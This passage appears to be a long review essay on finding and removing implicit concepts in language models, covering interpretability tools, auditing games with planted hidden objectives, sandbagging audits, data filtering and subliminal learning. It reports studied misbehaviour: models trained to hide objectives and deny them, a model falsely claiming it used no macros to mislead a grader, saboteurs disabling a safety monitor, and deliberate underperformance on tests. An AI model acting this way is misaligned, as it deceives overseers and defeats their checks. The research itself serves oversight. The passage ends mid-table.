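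The original method also didn't explain attention. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. The missing explanation is an induction head, one of the best-understood cases of one learned feature building on another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

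Other researchers can now check and improve on this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Knowledge that isn't a feature

Better dictionaries and graphs would still miss a concept that the network never represents. Smith argues that such concepts may be common. He accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent some things as directions, but thinks the strong hypothesis, that they represent everything this way, is probably false. If the strong hypothesis were true and every direction had a clear meaning, a complete list of features would completely describe the model, and people could in principle check the list for anything dangerous.

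Smith's main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess player knows how a knight moves because the rule is written somewhere in the player's mind. Something then has to read the rule and apply it. If that takes another written rule, the same problem recurs, so at some point there must be a mechanism that does the right thing without reading a rule. Dennett calls the knowledge built into such a mechanism tacit. Smith's example is AlphaZero choosing one move over another after searching 200 moves deep. The reason for the choice lies in the search as a whole and may not be represented in any single place in the system.

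The email model could have tacit knowledge too. Suppose it has no Q. A greeting starts with a lead of 3 points over other openings, and hurry and seniority each take away 2. The greeting still leads by 1 when only one of them is active, but it falls behind by 1 when both are, so the model leaves it out. The model behaves exactly as if it had Q, but Q isn't represented anywhere. A probe would still detect Q, and an autoencoder might still give it an item. An attribution graph would, in this case, correctly show two separate arrows to the output, from hurry and seniority.

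In simple cases, a graph of the mechanism can reveal tacit knowledge, but a long search is much harder to summarise. Still, Schut and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero's network that separate the plans its search chose from those it rejected, so at least some of the reasons for a plan appear in the network's activity.

Another reply to Smith was that existing methods can't distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and its being true with features people can't understand. Smith answered that finding a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the hypothesis would count against it. There is some evidence of that kind. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on two language models that found circular representations, which a single direction can't capture. These representations refute the simplest version of the strong hypothesis, but a version that allows features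 with several dimensions could account for them.

Tacit knowledge has mixed implications for Ruthenis's worry. A model that relies on it may need fewer stacked concepts than its behaviour suggests. But even a complete list of the model's features can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability. Smith still thinks finding features is useful for showing that a model does represent something worrying.

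### Practical results

By early 2025, researchers had tried sparse autoencoders on various practical tasks, often with disappointing results. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, no small set of items in an autoencoder's dictionary captures the concept a user needs. For example, dictionaries trained on pre-training text generally lack good items for refusing harmful requests, although dictionaries trained on chats have them. In tests by Chanin and colleagues, no autoencoder identified the first letters of words as well as a simple probe did. Sharkey and colleagues also say that interpretability methods in general have not been consistently useful in fair comparisons with other methods on realistic tasks.

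There are exceptions. They mention a single item that judged whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official labels of the dataset did.

The comparison with probes is fair for detecting a known concept, where a probe is usually the better choice. It is much less informative about finding unknown concepts, because without labels there is no probe to compare with. The search for the cause of emergent misalignment is a better test of that. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found their "toxic persona" feature without knowing what to look for, and Vetter and colleagues later found similar ones. Both teams started from a change in behaviour they needed to explain, and they found features that people could recognise.

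Many researchers have therefore lowered their expectations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a network's activity. Smith has since written that people value autoencoders mainly for exploration, though he leaves open whether they are worth the resources they take. Several groups are working on nested dictionaries that keep general and specific items side by side, which might reduce absorption. In the email example, such a dictionary could have separate items for hurry and Q, but someone would still have to notice that Q was worth investigating.

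## Asking a model to describe what it has learned

A researcher can ask a model about a concept without being able to name it. They can refer to it by the word that triggers it ("What does f do?"), by a set of examples, or by the model's own habits ("How much risk do you like to take?"), and let the model name it. This addresses Ruthenis's fear that people could not elicit concepts they don't know about, although checking whether the model's answer is true is harder than asking the question.

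### Models that describe their own habits

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions or writing insecure code. The models could then describe the behaviour. One trained to write insecure code stated, "The code I write is insecure." Some could also tell whether they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state its trigger.

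Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that most of these answers were either structured or assessed by how probable a word such as "risky" had become. This works when the researcher already knows which word to look for. If the concept is unfamiliar, the model has to describe it freely, which is a harder test.

A model might also describe itself the way an outsider would, by guessing from what models like it usually do. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides some evidence against this. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and they predicted this behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

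Even so, a model can use a concept well and describe it badly. A co-author of *Connecting the Dots* later ran an informal check on the function-learning task, comparing each model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with how well it could write each function's definition. The correlation was only about 0.16. In one case, the function was 1.75x and the model scored 82% on the unfamiliar inputs, but the definitions it wrote included x × 3.5, x × 2 and x × 15.23. Its predictions fit those definitions much worse than they fit the true function, so it was evidently not using them to work out its answers.

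### A new word and its meaning

Hewitt and colleagues devised a way to test free descriptions. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. They used 2,100 training examples for each concept. Each example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for, and an answer that showed the concept, such as one full of flattery.

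Next, they asked Gemma what the word meant. To check the reply, they put it in the word's place in the prompt and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples that the word or description closes. It can exceed 100% if the effect is stronger than in the training examples. These are the results for the seven concepts:

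| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemma didn't write the long descriptions alone. It answered twelve open questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a single instruction. Gemini could learn from how Gemma answered as well as from what it claimed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma may have used the word more often in its replies. The impressive 83% average for long descriptions therefore measures how much a capable reader can get out of Gemma, which isn't quite the same as Gemma's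 knowledge of itself.

The synonyms can also reflect the word an embedding started from instead of what it learned. Training started each embedding from an existing word, which was "single" for four of the concepts. One of these was frequent use of "like", for which Gemma's synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

### "Give me a lack answer"

Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Although the synonym seems odd, asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

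No reader would take "lack" to mean "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person reading Gemma's list would probably have dismissed "lack" as a mistake, and only the plug-in test showed that it was correct. So when a model's description of a concept looks like nonsense, we can't conclude that the model has failed to describe it.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, another open model. When asked about a word for answers suited to young children, the model sometimes coined other words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suggest that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, because the model had no examples of that word in an answer, so the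 coined words may not be names for the model's own concepts.

Another experiment used a concept closer to one that people can't name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to refer to answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model. A person can't see this property by reading an answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead.

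This shows that people can elicit a concept before it has a name. But the researchers could calculate the property, so they could collect examples without understanding what the answers had in common. If nobody suspects that a concept exists, nobody has a way to choose the examples.

### Abilities that prompts miss

A failed request doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) followed image generators as they trained on simple synthetic pictures. At certain points in training, changing a model's internal activity could make it manipulate a concept such as colour or size, but ordinary prompts could not do this until later.

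Those models were tiny, and the researchers knew which concepts to test. Still, the result shows that a model can have an ability before prompts can elicit it. Someone who tested the models only with prompts would have concluded that they had not learned the concept.

### Models that read activity

Instead of asking the model itself, researchers can train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model under study and fine-tuned it to accept activity as input. The prompt to this oracle contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add one recorded vector v to the activity h at each placeholder:

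h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have comparable influence. The oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words just before or after the recorded activity.

The most relevant test used 20 models fine-tuned for the game Taboo. Each had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word did not appear in the model's training data, so it was an implicit concept. The oracle had not been trained on activity from fine-tuned models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where a model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

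These are real successes, though a rate of 21% still leaves most secrets undiscovered. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a much simpler trick, which has the model itself complete a user's message that starts with words such as "The secret is".

Checking an oracle is difficult because its answers sound plausible whether or not they are right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can seem better than it is by reconstructing the original text from the activity and answering from that text, as any reader could. The Taboo test mostly avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

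*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of an oracle's free answers were too generic to check. Karvonen's oracle also tends to answer even when its confidence is low. One remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that agree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks two-option questions with the options in both orders and averages the results, since the order can affect the answer.

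An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in the activity from the oracle's ability to put it into the intended words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Descriptions good enough to rebuild the activity

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for an unknown concept. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activity vector h into a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces

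loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. A description that leaves out something important makes the rebuilt vector worse, so the verbalizer has a reason to include it even if no researcher thought to ask. After training, the descriptions preserved enough information to account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activity.

The team tested whether the descriptions reflect what the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot and had apparently planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to Opus's activity changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed a description so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and Opus chose odd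 numbers more often. No number in the edited text could have caused that directly, so this test is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important claims by other means.

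A more basic worry is that the two models might develop a private code. The reward depends on the reconstruction, not on whether a person would understand the description. A concept without an English name would be an obvious candidate for such a code. To reduce this risk, the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and penalised it for moving too far from them. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on the exact wording.

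That test can't rule out a code based on meaning. If the pair used "dogs" to stand for baking recipes, the description would still work in French. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by starting training with deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the pair reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normally trained pair, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

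Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. A description can identify the activity it came from without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who developed the method independently. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activity.

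Anthropic's results are somewhat more encouraging, because its larger models' descriptions became more informative over the course of training, as measured by tests with known answers. More tests of this kind would help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses facts that help a model predict text but that an assistant would rarely volunteer, such as the native language of someone writing in English. Such facts are much closer to implicit concepts than a passage's topic is.

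### What a model is in a position to say

These methods put a model's activity into words from outside, whereas Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of the activity the model itself can report. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that it averages. The reportable part of a representation is a combination of a few of these directions.

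In the vectors the team took from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for many concepts, this part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of each vector's variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, Sonnet thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped its representation for that of another item. The new item moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the reportable part, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest. Even this smaller effect vanished when they stopped the concept from re-entering the reportable part.

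Some of that difference follows from the method, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. The same directions also matter for silent reasoning, which is more surprising. When Sonnet completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it represents "spider" without writing it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. For a three-step calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its ranking in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, so a person can read every level of this small stack of computations.

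Other computations don't need the reportable part. Sonnet can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width, which requires some measure of how long the lines are. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties left the breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Sonnet answered 46. The same swap then changed the answer to 65.

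Asking can therefore lead a model to convert a concept it already uses into a form it can report. This helps with elicitation, but line length is a favourable case because it has a name and the numbers are single tokens. The lens can only name concepts with single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends such readings to longer names, but the concept must still have a name.

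Much of the other 93% of the variance belongs to the same familiar concepts, and most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the reportable part concern syntax and bookkeeping, so the rest is not necessarily full of alien concepts. But Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some of the lens's readings. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token names, or something meaningful they failed to recognise. An unnamed concept could look like any of the three. They also warn that a harmful behaviour might become so practised that it no longer passes through the reportable part.

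### Written reasoning as evidence

An overseer can also learn something from a model's written reasoning, without asking the model to describe itself. There is evidence that models use this text to work out their answers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each position in Sonnet, its score on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out the steps than if it had to answer directly. Writing apparently let it store results that it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

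But a model's written reasoning can leave things out. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the verbalizer's description of the model's internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

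Nobody can check directly whether Opus suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They showed signs of suspicion more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This held even where the written reasoning almost never mentioned a test. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its program claiming it had used none. The descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader, although nothing it wrote mentioned one.

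The suspicion of being tested is easy to put into words, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain why the model didn't mention it. Written reasoning can omit familiar concepts as well as strange ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This could be because Astra reasons with concepts people lack, or just because it writes down less of its reasoning. Either way, overseers would have to rely more on readings of internal activity, which are much harder to check.

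## Audits of models with planted hidden objectives

Readings of a model's internal activity are hard to check because usually nobody knows what the model has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or a secret, and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

### One objective, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that many later ones follow. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second network that scores the assistant's answers. The planted objective was to get high scores from such reward models, which can mean giving answers that are no better for the user. The researchers planted this objective partly by training the model on documents about the behaviour, and then trained the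 model not to admit to the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of the tools that led to it, and teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). Another technique from the same study makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal the secret when writing as the user.

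A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the people with language-model agents that could chat with the target, inspect its features and search its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may be too high, since the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

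Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning, but searching the data is much less promising when the concept is implicit. An auditor who finds documents describing a secret can read what it is. With the Hitler persona, a search could return only the harmless personal details, and the auditor would have to infer, as the model did, that they describe Hitler.

### Secrets that the training data leave out

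Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first two, the Taboo model with its secret word and a model that follows encoded instructions, also appear in the tests of activation oracles. The third learned the user's gender from 500 questions, such as ones about health, with answers that suited only a man or only a woman. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

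The training data state neither the Taboo word nor the gender, so this study is more relevant to the stacking claim than a game with descriptive documents.

The researchers gave a small language model, the auditor, the output of one technique at a time and measured how often it guessed the secret. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best techniques used only the audited model's text. In one, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. With this technique, and with the one that makes the model write the user's lines, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo model, because training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but asking for the word in another language helped noticeably.

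Techniques that read internal activity, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, also helped the auditor guess the gender and the encoded instruction, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active then. On ordinary prompts, where the model had to use what it knew, these techniques improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original model generally didn't help, so the signal came from what the audited model had learned.

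The auditor had a lot of help, though. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and for the gender it had only two options, so guessing would be right half the time. Completing "My secret is:" also works only if the secret can be put into words. The internal techniques had a similar advantage. Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than descriptions of features did, which Cywiński and colleagues attribute to the discrete nature of the secrets. A concept without a name would probably produce a much less useful list.

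### Success rates by tool

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained each model either on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that showed it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

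The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
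| Starting the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from an automated test, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the agent used the tools badly or not at all. The agent never tried the tool for continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

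Five of the tools read or changed the models' internal activity. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

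The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. Across all tools, the agent succeeded with 22.2% of them, compared with 51.3% of the easiest group. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to find implicit concepts, because a model has to learn those from data that don't describe them.

Some of the failures happened after a tool had found good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic, but the agents mistook this for flattery. In both cases, a short English phrase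 would have been the right answer. Agents that miss such a phrase when they have good evidence for it are unlikely to do better when no such phrase exists.

The tools did help in other cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder that showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8.

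### Do planted secrets behave like natural ones?

A quirk planted by a short burst of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens still varied greatly depending on how the quirk was planted. Quirks mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Quirks usually became much harder to find when a second model learned them from the first model's answers.

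Planting an objective can also distort the results in the other direction by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models from an existing set with a method that did less harm to their general abilities. The logit lens became more helpful on the models whose abilities recovered most, so a tool that fails on a damaged model might work on an undamaged one.

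An alternative is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for odd answers and edits the prompt to find their cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

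The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 such conversations and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Giving it an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions, although all three types of tool had helped in earlier games with planted secrets. The tools' readings usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

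This is a reason not to assume that success with planted secrets carries over to natural ones, although the task differs somewhat from an audit because Opus was told which behaviour to consider and the conversation already contained many clues. More training of the tools doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that extended training could make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks, although performance on every task had improved early on.

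### From a planted secret to a stacked concept

A planted secret is easier to find than the concepts Ruthenis worries about. People chose it, so it has a name or a short description, which is often in the training documents. It is usually one step deep, as in "if the topic is military, mention submarines", and nothing else in the model needs to be built on it.

The models that Wang and colleagues retrained come from a set called Pando, whose hidden rules are somewhat deeper. Each model learns a rule for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. The rule is a decision tree with up to four levels, and each level checks one attribute, so even the deepest rule may need only a series of simple checks. A stacked concept would require the model to compute something new from the result of one check and use it in the next.

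Pando has a better way of scoring auditors than AuditBench. Auditors propose a rule and are scored on how well it predicts the model's answers to new questions. In AuditBench, a guess has to match a description that the researchers wrote in advance, which would be impossible for a concept that nobody can describe. A more relevant game could plant a property that people can calculate but not perceive, like the one Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma with a new word, and score auditors on their predictions.

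Existing auditing games provide good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a nameable secret without being told what it is, but almost no evidence that they would recognise an unnamed concept if they found one.

### When the harmful effects are enough

Perhaps auditors don't have to recognise the concept. If a model deletes files it was supposed to repair, a developer can decide not to release it without knowing why it deleted them.

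Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this kind of audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. In one test, a saboteur disabled a safety monitor's detection functions when asked to stop the monitor from crashing. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among thousands of conversations.

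Looking only for effects works if the harm occurs often enough during the audit for someone to see it. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in 2,100 similar conversations is 1 − 0.999²¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 2%, but a model with millions of users would do it many times a day. Harm that requires a specific trigger is even harder to see. For example, an auditor who never mentions 1984 would learn nothing about what the Terminator model does in that year.

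Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a way to test for a behaviour without knowing its trigger. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let training adjust only a small share of the adapter's weights. If the model already has the behaviour, it should need less change to show it openly. They measure

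recovered share = score with limited training / score with full training

Other researchers had searched extensively for prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, misbehave. They found some that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. No one has compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, and the auditor still has to suspect the right kind of harm.

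People must also recognize that an effect is harmful. Each answer from the model that knows the user's gender looks ordinary on its own. Favouritism towards researchers from one company shows up only if someone compares how the model treats different people. An auditor who knows the concept knows which comparison to make, but one who doesn't might read thousands of answers without noticing a pattern. An unnamed concept would cause the most trouble at this step, especially if its effects were small and spread over many topics.

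The approach also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones, some of which had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. Training on a single correct answer to the test did restore the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too.

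## Removing a concept that no document states

Ruthenis argued that people can't train out a concept they don't know how to elicit. A developer can try to prevent or remove a concept at several stages, from choosing the training text to editing the finished model. Every method requires the developer to know something about the concept, but not always its name.

### Filtering the text

Developers can first try to remove a concept before training, by deleting text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on such subjects. In the stricter version of their filter, they deleted every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter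 models on the rest.

The filtered models performed much worse on the deleted subjects and about as well as before on others. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied later in training. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text and misses short passages on the unwanted subject in the documents that remain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about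 1/30.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 training steps, also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted text. A model with a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the amount used in pre-training.

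One filtered model withstood 300 million tokens while another caught up after 100,000, probably mostly because the tests differed. O'Brien's questions require specific facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style.

All three methods look for text about a subject that someone has named. The documents that reveal City 50337 are about distances, and the personal details behind the Hitler persona are harmless individually, so a filter for the concept would keep them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which looks for medical knowledge, can miss text that contains none but still improves a model's medical ability. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents, and they worry that much larger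 models might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. If a stacked concept depends on a few rare facts, deleting the documents that contain them might prevent it, but if gradient descent builds the concept from regularities found in nearly all text, there is no particular set of documents to delete.

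### A trait hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for a filter. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
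3. They fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers without the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often names cats more than before.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a broader family of such effects, in which human readers and language models find at most a slight trace of the trait in the data. In one variant, researchers transfer the bias without generating new data.

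There is a short explanation of why this can happen, which *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is a small number. If training on the numbers moves the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

When δ · Δ is positive and the step is small enough, the result is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. For example, if ε = 1, Δ = (1, 0) and δ = (0.1, 0.2), the change is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15.

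In a simplified case we can also see why δ · Δ should be positive. Let J be the matrix of slopes that relates the weights to the outputs on the number sequences. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference, a gradient step with learning rate η is δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Therefore

δ · Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖²

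A squared length can't be negative, whatever the text is about. The student moves towards the teacher in general, and the love of cats is part of what makes the teacher different.

This argument requires both models to start from θ₀. Cloud and colleagues also failed to transfer traits between models with independent random starts, so a shared starting model seemed to be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain in those runs over its own matched control:

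| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
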